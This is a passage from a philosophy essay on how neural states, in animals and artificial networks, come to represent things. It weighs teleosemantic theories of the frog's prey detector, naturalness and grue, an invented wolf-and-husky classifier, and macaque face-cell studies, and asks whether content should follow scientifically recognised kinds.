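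Metabolism is a more interesting candidate. If molecules that smell alike tend to be close together in the chemistry of living things, a grouping that looks arbitrary to a structural chemist may have a biological basis. Human smell could then have evolved to track the state of an odour's source, such as whether a fruit is ripe or meat has begun to rot, which would also fit Akins's emphasis on an animal's needs. But this would explain what human smell represents better than it explains what the network represents, because the network learned from people's descriptions and not from metabolic reactions.

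Synthetic musks could help separate these possibilities. Nitro musks are made in laboratories and play no part in ordinary metabolism, yet people describe them with the same word as musks from animals and plants. If the network puts them near natural musks, it is following human descriptions in a case that metabolism can't explain. But the network did worst on the musk label, so if it puts them far from natural musks, that might only mean it had not learned the category well.

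## Why prefer referents that science recognises?

A point on the odour map might refer to how a molecule smells to people, to membership in a mixed set of structures, or to something about metabolism. Only metabolism already helps biologists explain other things, and many people would count that in its favour. The preference for scientific kinds turns this reaction into a rule that we should choose candidate referents that science recognises over those it doesn't. The chosen referents would mostly be natural kinds, such as gold or horses, whose members share properties for a common reason, so learning about some members supports predictions about the rest.

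Some preference among properties seems unavoidable, because no record of what triggers a state narrows the candidates down to one. The rule supplies such a preference, though it can look like mere deference to scientists.

### Grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Pick a future date, say the start of the year 2100. A thing is grue if and only if

someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or nobody does and it is blue.

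Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence perfectly fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald first dug up in 2101 will be green if the first generalisation is true and blue if the second is.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are examined before 2100 and are blue, or are not examined before then and are green. People who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen". For them, "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman instead preferred "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more successful predictions.

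The same problem arises for an internal state. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs, shows 100 of them to a network and notes which ones activate a certain artificial neuron. If we treat a property as any way of sorting the photographs into two groups, 2⁹⁰⁰ properties fit the record, because each of the other 900 photographs could go in either group. Testing another photograph halves that number, but even testing all 1,000 would leave open how the property sorts photographs outside the collection.

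### Naturalness as a guide to reference

David Lewis, in papers from 1983 and 1984, argued that some properties are objectively privileged over others. He was partly answering Hilary Putnam, who had shown that one can shuffle the referents of words without making any true sentence false. Suppose Ann is tall and Bob is not. Let "Ann" refer to Bob, let "Bob" refer to Ann, and let "tall" apply only to Bob. "Ann is tall" is still true and "Bob is tall" is still false. If the only requirement on reference is that people's sentences come out true, nothing rules out the shuffled scheme.

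Lewis, developing a suggestion by Gary Merrill, added that the right referent has to be eligible as well as fit how people use the word, and that more natural properties are more eligible. Philosophers call this idea reference magnetism. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other and tend to have the same effects. The perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. The longer the definition another property needs in those terms, the less natural it is. Even if green is a mixed set of reflectances, defining grue takes two such sets and a date, so green is still more natural.

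Counting naturalness as well as fit offers a simple answer to the disjunction problem. In the earlier example, "horse, or a cow at night" fitted all hundred occurrences of a state and "horse" fitted only ninety. "Horse" can still be the referent because it is more natural, and the ten cows are then errors. But Lewis did not say exactly how much naturalness makes up for poor fit. If it counted for too much, every state would refer to something like mass, and if it counted for too little, the long disjunctions would return.

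Lewis's measure also differs from a preference for whatever science recognises. A definition of "fly" in terms of fundamental physics would be very long, perhaps longer than a definition of "small dark moving thing". Jonathan Schaffer has argued that natural properties come from every level of science, including biology and psychology. Anyone who wants naturalness to favour "fly" needs something like his broader view.

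Interpretability researchers cannot avoid such choices either. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses one has already assumed that features are rarely active and that each has its own direction, even though the tool seems to find features without human guidance. This shows that researchers need some assumptions, but not that they should take them from the current scientific ontology.

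### Why a state keeps working in new cases

Lewis's proposal does not explain why naturalness should matter to a frog or an image classifier. One reason it matters is that both have to deal with things they have never encountered. A state that guided an animal well in the past will continue to do so only if the new cases have something relevant in common with the old ones. Members of a natural kind have such features in common for a reason, whereas members of an arbitrary collection share nothing that would carry over to the next case.

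Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe generalisation in networks in a similar way. Data have structure if a description of the process behind them is shorter than the data. A table of a pendulum's positions can be any length, but an equation and a starting position reproduce all of it. A network generalises when it learns such regularities from its training data. A network trained on randomised data can memorise them, but it learns no regularity that it can apply to new examples.

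Shea prefers natural properties as referents because they give better causal explanations. Suppose a population of frogs has always fed on three species of fly. Each species helped the frogs survive for the same reason, that it was a fly or a flying, nutritious object. Saying that the frogs' detectors represent this shared property gives a better explanation than saying they represent "species 1, species 2 or species 3", and it also covers any fourth species that arrives later. The same test excludes "a fly close enough for its light to have reached the frog". This was true of every fly the frogs caught, but no biologist would mention it when explaining why catching flies helped them survive. Shea limits the argument to simple systems, because people can combine concepts at will and so can think about arbitrary disjunctions.

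### Building content from a real kind

In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez gives real kinds a more direct role. He imagines a creature, Democritus, who has inherited a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby and makes him eat it. For generations, most such things have been peaches, which are good for him. The mechanism's "on" state could mean "orange round thing", "peach", "food" or "something good for digestion".

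Natural selection cannot choose between these descriptions. To see why, suppose that in 100 situations there are 45 peaches and 5 orange balls, that the mechanism switches on for all 50, and that a peach is worth 10 units of fitness while biting a ball costs 2. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

- **As a peach detector**, the mechanism has 45 successes worth 10 each and 5 false alarms costing 2 each, a total of 450 − 10 = 440.
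- **As a detector of orange round things**, it has 50 successes worth 8.8 each on average and no false alarms, a total of 50 × 8.8 = 440.

Theories that start from what an animal can detect tend towards "orange round thing" as the referent, and then towards patterns on the retina, while theories that start from what benefits the animal tend towards "something good for digestion".

Martínez stops trying to choose and instead builds the content from all the candidates. He relies on an account of natural kinds by the philosopher Richard Boyd, on which a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. His procedure has three steps:

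1. Start with a few of the properties that explain why the detector spread, such as being orange and round and being nutritious.
2. Find the mechanism that keeps these properties occurring together. Here it is the reproduction of peach trees.
3. Add every other property that the same mechanism keeps together with them, such as having a certain DNA.

The procedure's result is the kind *peach*. Starting from "round and edible" instead would lead through the same mechanism to the same kind, so the procedure gives one answer where selection alone gives many. If a biologist shows Democritus a cardboard orange, Democritus's state falsely represents it as a peach.

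The mechanism must not be too broad. If the whole Earth regulated itself like an organism, that process would hold peaches and the planet's iron core together in one cluster, and the core would become part of the content. Martínez therefore chooses the mechanism with the smallest cluster, meaning the one that every rival mechanism's cluster contains. He admits that more work is needed to separate this mechanism from the conditions it depends on, such as fertile soil and an atmosphere with oxygen.

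On Boyd's account, whether a cluster counts as a kind depends partly on its usefulness to a scientific discipline. Martínez replaces usefulness with the cluster's role in explaining why the detector exists, because he does not want the content of an animal's state to depend on scientists' goals. His theory therefore requires peaches to be a real kind, whether or not anyone recognises them as one. A list of scientific kinds is useful evidence about which clusters are real, but it does not determine the state's content.

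Shea objects that the kind behind a signal may not be what the animal needs. He describes a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools of water. In its habitat, nearly all such pools are inside pitcher plants, and the frog finds them by the look and smell of the plants. The pitcher plant is the kind that explains why these cues go together. But a frog that laid its eggs in a pool elsewhere would have made no mistake, so Shea thinks the frog's internal state represents water. This seems right to me, and it means a kind can explain why a signal is reliable without being what the signal is about.

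### Would success otherwise be a miracle?

Scientific realists often argue from the success of science. In Putnam's words, realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this "no miracles" argument to neural networks in two stages.

The first stage treats a trained network as a kind of theory, because it is compact, is built from past data and predicts new data. Networks play Go, classify images and write code extremely well. Their internal states probably correspond to real things, since this success would otherwise be an astonishing coincidence.

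The second stage concerns the researcher's explanation of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that generalises contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", which consists of the representations it has learned and the computations it performs on them. Researchers can't directly compare a proposed explanation with this one. But if the proposal correctly predicts the activity at each layer, and interventions show that the states are real representations, it would be another remarkable coincidence if the proposal were entirely wrong. Their example of a good explanation concerns modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. They acknowledge that other explanations fit less well layer by layer, and that the statistical tests used in practice may be far too weak to support the conclusion.

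The argument can also mislead if true theories are rare. Suppose that 1% of candidate theories are roughly true, that 95% of these succeed, and that 5% of false theories succeed too. The probability that a successful theory is true is then

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

Colin Howson criticised the no-miracles argument on these grounds. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann defended a version that starts from how often theories in a whole field succeed, which gives some indication of how common true theories are. A similar defence for networks would need to count the failed networks too, since engineers usually discard them.

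The kind of success also matters. Phlogiston chemists correctly predicted how some metals would behave in acids, but this was evidence for the patterns they had found in such reactions, not for phlogiston itself. Similarly, a classifier that relies on snow to recognise wolves will do well as long as the wolves appear on snow. A classifier's success supports "wolf" over "animal on snow" only if it also classifies wolves on grass and huskies on snow correctly.

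Even if the no-miracles argument is sound, it shows only that successful networks represent something real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that people will learn new biology by studying networks trained on proteins, which assumes that some of what those networks represent is not yet part of biology. The argument therefore supports a preference for real structure, and supports the current scientific ontology only as a partial record of that structure.

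### The frog's prey detector

Philosophers have tested these ideas most often on the frog. A frog darts its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies but may be pellets an experimenter has hung on a wire. In the simplified version philosophers discuss, each cell in an array in the retina triggers a strike at a different location. When one of these cells fires, does it represent a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing?

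Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether the frog's cell represents flies or small dark moving things. If all the small dark moving things in the frog's habitat were flies, snapping at small dark moving things was exactly as useful as snapping at flies. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes, and a fly's being small and dark does not nourish a frog, any more than the sound of a heartbeat keeps an animal alive. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this reply is not enough, because the fly's appearance caused the cell to fire and its nutrients fed the frog. Selection favoured a process that needed both steps, so a theory of content still needs a way to determine which one matters.

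Millikan looks at what the frog's prey-catching system needs from the signal. Past strikes helped that system only when there was food at the right place, so the state means "frog food". This reasoning does not favour natural kinds, since things count as frog food because frogs can live on them.

Critics reply that successful strikes also required an uninfected fly and no crow nearby, and these conditions do not seem to be part of the content. Millikan answers a similar worry about male hoverflies, which chase passing shadows in search of females. Mating succeeds only if the female is fertile, but Millikan holds that the male's detector carries no information about fertility. Martínez disputes this. Suppose a female is present 10% of the time, and the detector fires at 90% of females, fertile or not, and on 5% of other occasions. It then fires 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5% of the time overall,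 but 90% of the time when a fertile female is present, so its firing raises the probability that a fertile female is present. Requiring the state to carry information therefore does not exclude "fertile" from the content.

Karen Neander looks instead at what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. It has never been sensitive to nutrients, so selection cannot have favoured it for detecting them. On her theory, the state means roughly "small dark moving thing", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly. A frog can still make errors. For example, one with damage to the thalamus, a brain area, may try to catch an experimenter's hand. Her theory also has to exclude the pattern of light on the retina, which triggers the cell too. She excludes it because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Nicholas Agar combines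 the visual and nutritional conditions into "small dark moving food".

Paul Pietroski invented a case that more clearly separates what an animal needs from what it is sensitive to. His imaginary kimu like the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means "fewer snorf this way", although a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it. On Neander's theory, it means "red". Pietroski thinks "red" is plainly right. Shea gives such intuitions little weight and thinks that, if kimu are as simple as the frog's detector, their state represents the direction free of snorf.

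Selection favoured frogs that could catch a fly at a particular location, so Shea asks which correlation most directly explains how the frog does this. He excludes the pattern on the retina because it explains the frog's success only by correlating with a fly. He also excludes "something worth eating" as too general, because frogs use other internal states to catch other prey. "Fly" and "flying nutritious object" remain, and they explain the frog's success equally well. "Fly" is itself ambiguous, since it might cover only the true flies or other flying invertebrates as well. Shea accepts this vagueness and says that the state represents something "flyish", because he sees no reason why such a simple system should make finer distinctions.

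Two test cases show what each theory relies on: the pellet, and a small, dark beetle that flies past and would make a good meal.

| Theory | Content | What decides it | Is snapping at the pellet an error? | Is snapping at the beetle an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | The frog's needs | Yes | No |
| Neander | Small dark moving thing | The frog's visual processing | No | No |
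| Agar | Small dark moving food | Both needs and visual processing | Yes | No |
| Shea | Something flyish | The frog's task, with some preference for natural properties | Yes | No definite answer |
| Strict preference for biological kinds | Fly, in the narrow sense | Membership of a biological group | Yes | Yes |

Only the strict preference for kinds makes snapping at the beetle a definite mistake, although eating it only benefits the frog. Snapping at the pellet can be a mistake without any preference for kinds, because on Millikan's theory the frog's needs alone give that result. The preference is more useful for excluding arbitrary disjunctions, such as a list of three species. It also doesn't settle which science to consult, and an ecologist may classify the frog's prey differently from a specialist in insects.

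### Can scientists' own descriptions decide?

Neander thinks that agreement between a theory's predictions and what neuroscientists say these cells represent can help to confirm the theory. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content*, a paper for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, argues that such agreement cannot be used to test a theory. For the test to be fair, scientists would have to describe the same state in the same way each time, and their descriptions would have to be reliable and independent of the theory under test.

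The first requirement fails for a cell in the moth's ear called A2. Different research papers connect it with ultrasound, with bats' echolocation calls and with the risk of being eaten by a bat. This is much like the dispute about the frog, since the ear responds to ultrasound but the risk is what matters to the moth. The scientists may be naming whichever part of the causal chain interests them rather than disagreeing, but then we cannot tell from their words which part is the content. Scientists also use terms such as "signal" and "response" without making clear whether they mean representation.

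A philosopher could instead work out what content a scientific explanation requires, whatever words the scientists use. Neander does this for T5-2 cells in the toad's visual system, which respond to wormlike shapes. Scientists explain how the cells come to be sensitive to such shapes, not to prey as such, so she concludes that the cells represent wormlike things. The conference paper objects that this follows only if a state must be causally sensitive to what it represents. That premise comes from her own theory, so the explanation cannot independently support it.

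The objection is convincing against Neander's argument, but it does not show that every such reconstruction is circular. Shea defends his own view by asking which content best explains behaviour. Suppose a toad moves to a place full of small, dark, moving things that are not flies and begins to starve. If its states represent only small, dark, moving things, they are all accurate and do little to explain why the toad is doing badly. If they represent flies, the toad is starving because it keeps making mistakes. A defender of Neander can reply that she is explaining how toads detect prey, which is a different question. Shea answers that we can ask that question only if what an animal represents can differ from the cues it uses.

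Egan's view that content depends on researchers' interests would explain why scientists' descriptions vary. An objection in the conference paper is that mainstream psychology regularly explains behaviour by whether states are accurate. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, also defends the role of content in explanation, using a case where content is meant to be both essential and naturalistic.

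The preference for scientific kinds could still be correct even if neuroscientists' descriptions can't be used to decide between theories of content. The preference relies on biologists to say which groups of animals are real kinds, and they can do that without any view about what a frog's cells represent. But for the same reason, their judgement that flies are a real kind is not evidence that the frog's state refers to flies.

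## How can that preference mislead, and what would neutrality require?

Zoologists classified flies to understand insects. Their classification may still be a good guide to what a frog's brain represents, but it may also mislead researchers. To avoid such mistakes, the ontology-neutral default requires researchers to describe what a state tracks and how the system uses it before asking whether science recognises the thing tracked.

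### The argument in steps

The case for the default combines claims that different writers hold, though none of those named below puts them together in this way:

1. The content we ascribe to a state should help to explain what the system does. Shea and Heemskerk both defend this.
2. Which content does so depends on what the state tracks and how the system uses it. Egan denies that content explains anything, but she too holds that tracking alone would not justify ascribing a content.
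3. Scientists drew up their lists of kinds to explain other things, such as chemical reactions and the descent of species. They also revise the lists, as chemists did when they gave up phlogiston.
4. So the fact that science recognises a kind is not in itself a reason to think that a given state represents it.
5. So researchers should describe tracking and use first, without favouring recognised candidates, and ask about scientific standing afterwards.

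Even familiar categories can lack scientific standing. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, notes that biologists tend to think there is no such thing as a fish, because the category is such a jumble, and that the same is true of trees. An ecologist can still explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees. A heron presumably has some internal state that tracks fish, and it would be odd to say that state refers to nothing just because taxonomists don't recognise the category.

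The weakest step is from the third claim to the fourth. A list that people made for one purpose can be useful for another. A state that tracks a natural kind will probably keep working in new cases, so scientific recognition is some evidence about which properties are worth tracking, even if it is poor evidence about what a particular state does track.

Defenders of the default can respond to this with a weak or a strong version. In the weak version, researchers consider scientific standing only at the end of the inquiry, when they may use it to explain why a state is reliable, to predict its response to untested things, or to choose between candidates that fit equally well. In the strong version, scientific standing never counts, even to break a tie.

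The strong version has trouble with Shea's frogs and their three species of fly. A defender could follow Shea and prefer "fly" to the list of species because a shared property explains the benefit to the frogs, whether or not any scientist recognises that property. But she needs a way to tell shared properties from arbitrary lists, and biology is the obvious place to look for one.

### Three ways to force a match

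Researchers who expect every state to match a recognised kind can make three sorts of mistake:

- **A false match.** They choose the nearest recognised kind, although the state tracks something else.
- **A false verdict of emptiness.** They find no recognised kind that fits and conclude that the state has no referent.
- **A false split.** They say that the state means one recognised kind on some occasions and another on others, although the system treats all these occasions alike.

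An invented case shows how each mistake could happen. A network sorts photographs, and one of its possible answers is "wolf". A researcher finds an internal state that is either on or off and records its response to 1,000 photographs.

| Photographs | Number | State on |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves on snow | 100 | 95 |
| Huskies on snow | 100 | 92 |
| Wolves on grass | 100 | 6 |
| Huskies on grass | 100 | 4 |
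| Everything else | 600 | 3 |

The state comes on 200 times. Two numbers measure how well a candidate content fits this record. Precision is the share of those 200 photographs that fit the candidate. Recall is the share of the photographs fitting the candidate that turn the state on. There are 200 wolves altogether, so for "wolf" both numbers are

(95 + 6) / 200 = 50.5%.

There are also 200 photographs of a husky or a wolf on snow, and for that candidate both numbers are

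(95 + 92) / 200 = 93.5%.

Precision and recall can each mislead without the other. Many zoologists class dogs and wolves as a single species, which would cover 400 of the photographs. That species is a respectable scientific kind, and its precision as a candidate is 197/200 = 98.5%, higher than any so far. But its recall is only 197/400, or about 49%, because the state misses about half of those photographs.

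The researcher then forces the state on while the network processes a photograph of a sheep, and the network outputs "wolf". This shows that the state helps produce the output, but not that it represents wolves, because a photograph of a husky on snow also turns the state on and presumably leads to the same output.

| Rule | Content | Can the state be in error? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the recognised kind that matches the answer | Wolf | Yes, for 198 of the 1,000 photographs |
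| Accept a recognised kind only if it fits well | None | No, because it has no content |
| Choose a recognised kind separately for each occasion | Wolf for some photographs, husky for others | When on, only for the 3 photographs of other things |
| Describe tracking and use first | Husky or wolf, on snow; the network uses it as grounds for answering "wolf" | Yes, for 26 photographs |
| Choose whatever fits the record best | The 200 photographs that turned it on | Never |

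The first three rules lead to the false match, the false verdict of emptiness and the false split. The label "wolf" also leads to bad predictions. If the state represented wolves reliably, replacing the snow with grass should barely change the response, but it cuts it from 95% to 6%. Someone who used this state to count wolves in summer would miss nearly all of them.

A defender of "wolf" can reply that the state is a wolf detector despite its precision of 50.5%, since a state can have a function that it performs badly. If engineers trained the network to name wolves, the later layers can do their job only if a wolf is present when the state comes on. Millikan's theory could therefore give the content "wolf" and count the huskies as errors. The training history would also matter, because if every wolf in the training photographs stood on snow and there were no huskies, the state could have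 been kept in training because it found wolves, and nothing during training would have shown the difference between wolves and snow.

The neutral description clarifies what this dispute is about but does not settle it. Both sides accept that the state tracks huskies and wolves on snow and that the network treats it as a sign of a wolf. One side says the state misrepresents a husky, so an engineer might try to retrain the detector. The other says the state is accurate but the network misuses it, so an engineer might instead try to change how later layers use the detector's signal.

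### Cells for properties without names

Neuroscientists have found real states whose best description is just as awkward. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) studied cells in macaque face patches, regions of the visual system that respond strongly to faces. One might expect such a cell to represent a particular person, or a feature with a familiar name, such as a long nose.

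Heemskerk writes that Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and used a statistical technique to find the combinations of measurements that varied most. They kept 25 combinations for shape, meaning the positions of the landmarks, and 25 for appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin, so 50 numbers specified a face. Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code* reports that they then showed two macaques 2,000 faces with known values. They recorded from 205 cells, with 106 in one patch and 99 in another, according to Scientific American's *How We Save Face*.

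A simple rule predicted each cell's firing. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a later study of face cells, writes it as

r = c · f + c₀,

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of numbers for the face, c is a list of weights for the cell and c₀ is a constant. The dot means that one multiplies each number in f by the matching weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of faces, and the cell responds to how far along that direction a face lies.

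For example, suppose two numbers are enough to specify a face, and a cell has weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of 0. The cell responds identically to faces with the values (1, 3) and (2, 1), because 2 + 3 and 4 + 1 both equal 5. Chang and Tsao confirmed this by creating faces that looked drastically different but drew identical responses from single cells. A cell like this cannot by itself stand for one individual. Using about 200 cells together, however, they could reconstruct with high accuracy the face a monkey was looking at.

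On average, a cell responded to 6.1 of the 50 dimensions. The first shape dimension combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Anatomists have no name for that combination, or for a weighted mixture of about six such combinations. Forcing the cell into a familiar category would have misdescribed it, and dismissing it because no familiar category fitted would have meant ignoring a rule that predicts its firing well.

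The figure of 6.1 depends on which dimensions the researchers use, so it is not simply a fact about the monkey. For example, in two dimensions, a cell with weights (1, 0) responds to one dimension. If the researchers rotate their axes by 45 degrees, the same cell has weights of about (0.71, 0.71) and responds to both. Its predicted firing stays the same because the coordinates of each face change to match. The direction is therefore a better candidate for what the cell tracks than any list of named dimensions.

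In a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that it "cracked the code" for recognising faces. They point out that researchers had long reported such variation in firing and had proposed that groups of cells recognise faces together. They call the idea of one cell for each face a straw man. This makes the study less novel, but it does not restore the familiar categories.

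Heemskerk uses Chang and Tsao's study against Egan's view that only the mathematics explains what a mechanism does. Cells in one group of patches respond mainly to shape, and those in another mainly to appearance. Both groups perform the same kind of calculation, so he concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by content. Egan could answer that the two groups use different weights, which is a mathematical difference. Heemskerk replies that the mathematics doesn't explain why the weights are what they are, or how they help a monkey recognise a face. He also denies that the study shows that any cell represents faces as such. Chang and Tsao defined "shape" precisely and tested it, but they used "face" only in its everyday sense.

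The evidence about use is weaker. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the cells' activity and suggested that the brain reads the cells in a similar way. Heemskerk accepts that this suggestion needs further tests, and cites a 2018 experiment in which only some of the information that researchers could extract from brain activity was related to what people then did.

### When the same firing changes its meaning

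Newer work from Tsao's group suggests that a face cell's weights are not fixed. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from face patches in three macaques. In the main experiment, the animals viewed 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. Using a set of visual features that covered both faces and objects, they calculated two directions for each cell, one from its responses to objects and one from its responses to faces.

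From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the cells' directions for faces and for objects agreed. The cells responded more to anything with face-like features, which is useful for detecting faces. At around 100 milliseconds, the directions for faces changed within 20 milliseconds, while those for objects stayed the same. In one patch, 62% of the cells analysed clearly reversed their preference along the two main dimensions, and in another patch 57% did. Many cells also began to respond to finer differences. One cell's new direction ran from faces with close-set eyes, a sharp chin, a masculine look and light skin to faces with the opposite features.

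This change helped tell individuals apart. Shi and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct faces from early activity, and it failed completely on late activity. A decoder trained on late activity also failed on early activity. The same firing rate can therefore indicate a more face-like image at 90 milliseconds and something quite different at 130.

It seems right to give one cell two contents here, so not every split is a mistake. A split is well supported when the system's processing changes at the boundary. In the invented classifier, the state showed no sign of behaving differently for wolves and huskies on snow, and the only reason for a split was that English has a word for each. But the monkeys in this experiment were only looking, and the researchers did the decoding. The evidence for the split would be stronger if researchers could show that later brain areas also use early and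 late activity differently.

A state can also carry several contents at once. Hacohen and Vishne's *Neural Representations Without Original Content* discusses a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched moving red and green dots, and a cue signalled whether to report the main direction of movement or the main colour. The researchers recorded from more than 1,000 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions. Most of these neurons responded to a mixture of things, such as movement, colour and the animal's choice, but movement and colour could be told apart in the activity of the whole group.

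Hacohen and Vishne show how this is possible with two neurons. Let X be the movement and Y the colour, both as numbers, and suppose that the neurons fire at the rates

n₁ = ½X + ½Y and n₂ = ½X − ½Y.

If X is 6 and Y is 2, the rates are 4 and 2. If X is 5 and Y is 3, they are 4 and 1. The first neuron fires at the same rate in both cases, so you can't work out X or Y from its rate alone. But the sum of the two rates is always X and the difference is always Y. It would therefore be wrong to label either neuron "movement" or "colour".

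Hacohen and Vishne conclude, more controversially, that what a state represents depends partly on the researcher. They argue that representing X means representing only X. If one state represents both movement and colour, it must therefore represent each relative to something, such as one aspect of the task. In their view, the two aspects always occur together in nature, and only a researcher can separate them, by attending to one.

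The experiment gives good reason to allow several contents, but much weaker reason to think that researchers create them. A state could represent movement for one process and colour for another even if nobody studied it, just as a town can be north of one river and south of another without anyone attending to either. One could also say that there are two vehicles, the sum of the rates and the difference between them, since these physical quantities can vary independently. Hacohen and Vishne treat the whole group of neurons as a single vehicle because neither neuron alone tracks movement or colour. But the sum and the difference can both depend on the whole group without being the same vehicle.

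### Could any property then count as content?

If researchers stop favouring recognised kinds, it may seem that they must take every strange property seriously, including grue. Even a list of the 200 photographs that turned the state on in the invented case fits the record perfectly, though nobody would think the state represents that list.

We can rule out the list with new photographs, because it predicts nothing about them, whereas "husky or wolf, on snow" predicts which of them will turn the state on. But grue makes the same predictions as green until the chosen date, so we need a different argument to rule it out.

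Heemskerk answers that, to represent a property, a system must be able both to detect it and to decode it, meaning that later parts of the system can recover the information. In an example he borrows from Neander, a grue detector would need a green detector, a blue detector and a clock that switches between them on the right date. An ordinary colour detector has no clock, so it does not represent grue.

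A second limit is how the brain decodes the signal. Heemskerk imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. A researcher who knew the date could use its firing rate to detect grue. But if every later neuron treats any rate above 50 as 50, the brain cannot use this signal to tell green from blue, so it cannot use it to detect grue either.

These limits meet the neutral default's need for limits that come from the system rather than from a list of scientific kinds, but they are not neutral between theories of content. The invented network can detect fur, ears and white backgrounds, but not ancestry, which is part of what makes an animal a wolf. Strictly limiting content to what the network can detect would therefore rule out "wolf" even if the state fitted wolves perfectly. Heemskerk accepts a similar result for toads, which he thinks may be able to decode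 the presence of little black dots but not of flies. Shea and Millikan would object that this leaves out what the animal needs. Someone who wants to stay neutral on that dispute can use the limits to exclude grue-like candidates but should not assume that everything outside them is irrelevant.

Several descriptions may still fit: the network's state might track "husky or wolf, on snow" or "large dog-like animal on a pale background". Photographs of malamutes and white sand would help decide between them. Heemskerk accepts some indeterminacy as long as it makes no difference to the explanation. This seems reasonable, since scientists do not expect perfect precision from their other terms.

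### Is there still room for error?

A more serious worry is that the disjunction problem will return: describing what a state tracks will turn every mistake into part of its content. Huskies on snow looked like errors when the content was described as "wolf", but they are correct if it is "husky or wolf, on snow". One could also extend the description to the six wolves on grass, the four huskies on grass and the three other photographs, which would make them correct too.

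A disjunctive content can still be false, however. Hacohen and Vishne give the example of a state that means "red or moving left", which would be correct for a green object moving left but wrong for one moving right. In the invented case, reading the content as "husky or wolf, on snow" leaves 13 false alarms and 13 misses. This reading needs a reason why the content should include those cases and no others.

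One reason is that the extra cases do not help predict anything. Most new photographs of different wolves on grass will probably leave the state off, as 94 out of 100 did before, so adding "or a wolf on grass" would make the description worse. But fit and prediction are not enough to settle the description, because a detector can make the same mistake reliably. If the state came on for every white sheep on snow, a purely predictive description would have to include those sheep, even if responding to them made the network perform worse.

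The standard for error must therefore come partly from the system's task or from how it uses the state, as it does for Baker and colleagues. If confusing sheep with wolves makes the network fail at the task it was trained for, that is a reason to treat the state's responses to sheep as errors. The same reasoning applies to huskies, so anyone who counts them as part of the content needs more evidence than the 92% response. They might show that later layers use this state only to narrow the choice, and rely on other states to distinguish a husky from a wolf. Forcing the state on and getting the answer "wolf" is evidence against including huskies in the content.

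Representations can still be wrong if we are neutral about scientific kinds, but neutrality alone doesn't explain what makes them wrong. The preference for scientific kinds explained this easily, because applying a representation to anything outside the kind counted as a mistake. Under the neutral default, explaining error requires a theory of function or an account of the task.

Richmond's less demanding account compares misrepresentations to imperfect crystals. Mineralogists describe an ideal structure and set aside crystals that depart from it, unless the departure is interesting. In his view, neuroscientists similarly model a process that recognises faces and call the cases that do not fit "misrepresentations". If someone mistakes a perfect replica for a face, it matters little whether we call that an error, and we should ask instead what it reveals about how face perception works.

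This is a fair description of much research, but it makes error depend on what scientists choose to set aside. It is less helpful when we want to explain an animal's mistakes, as with Shea's starving toad, which would be failing even if nobody had built a model of it.

### Can anyone describe a state without theory?

Complete neutrality may not be possible. In *When Naturalisms Collide*, Hochstein argues that researchers must take a view about what exists before they can design an experiment or judge whether it succeeded. He discusses the "cognitive map", a term the psychologist Edward Tolman introduced in 1948 to explain how rats find their way through mazes.

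Textbooks usually credit Tolman with discovering that rats have maps in their heads. Hochstein cites Tyler Delmore, who thinks Tolman meant the map as a metaphor for relations between causes of behaviour. Tolman belonged broadly to the behaviourist tradition, which did not accept internal representations. In the 1970s, John O'Keefe and colleagues took the map literally and looked for it in the firing of place cells, the cells in the hippocampus that respond to an animal's location. According to Hochstein, Tolman and O'Keefe's group made different assumptions about what could exist, which led to different theories, experiments and measures of success.

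Philosophers who accept the same recordings still disagree. Egan treats talk of what place cells represent as a gloss. William Bechtel thinks much of the research aims to discover what they represent. Others deny that the cells represent anything. Mario Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto note that place cells fire before a rat moves, which could mean that the rat is planning a route, but they suggest the firing may simply be part of the movement.

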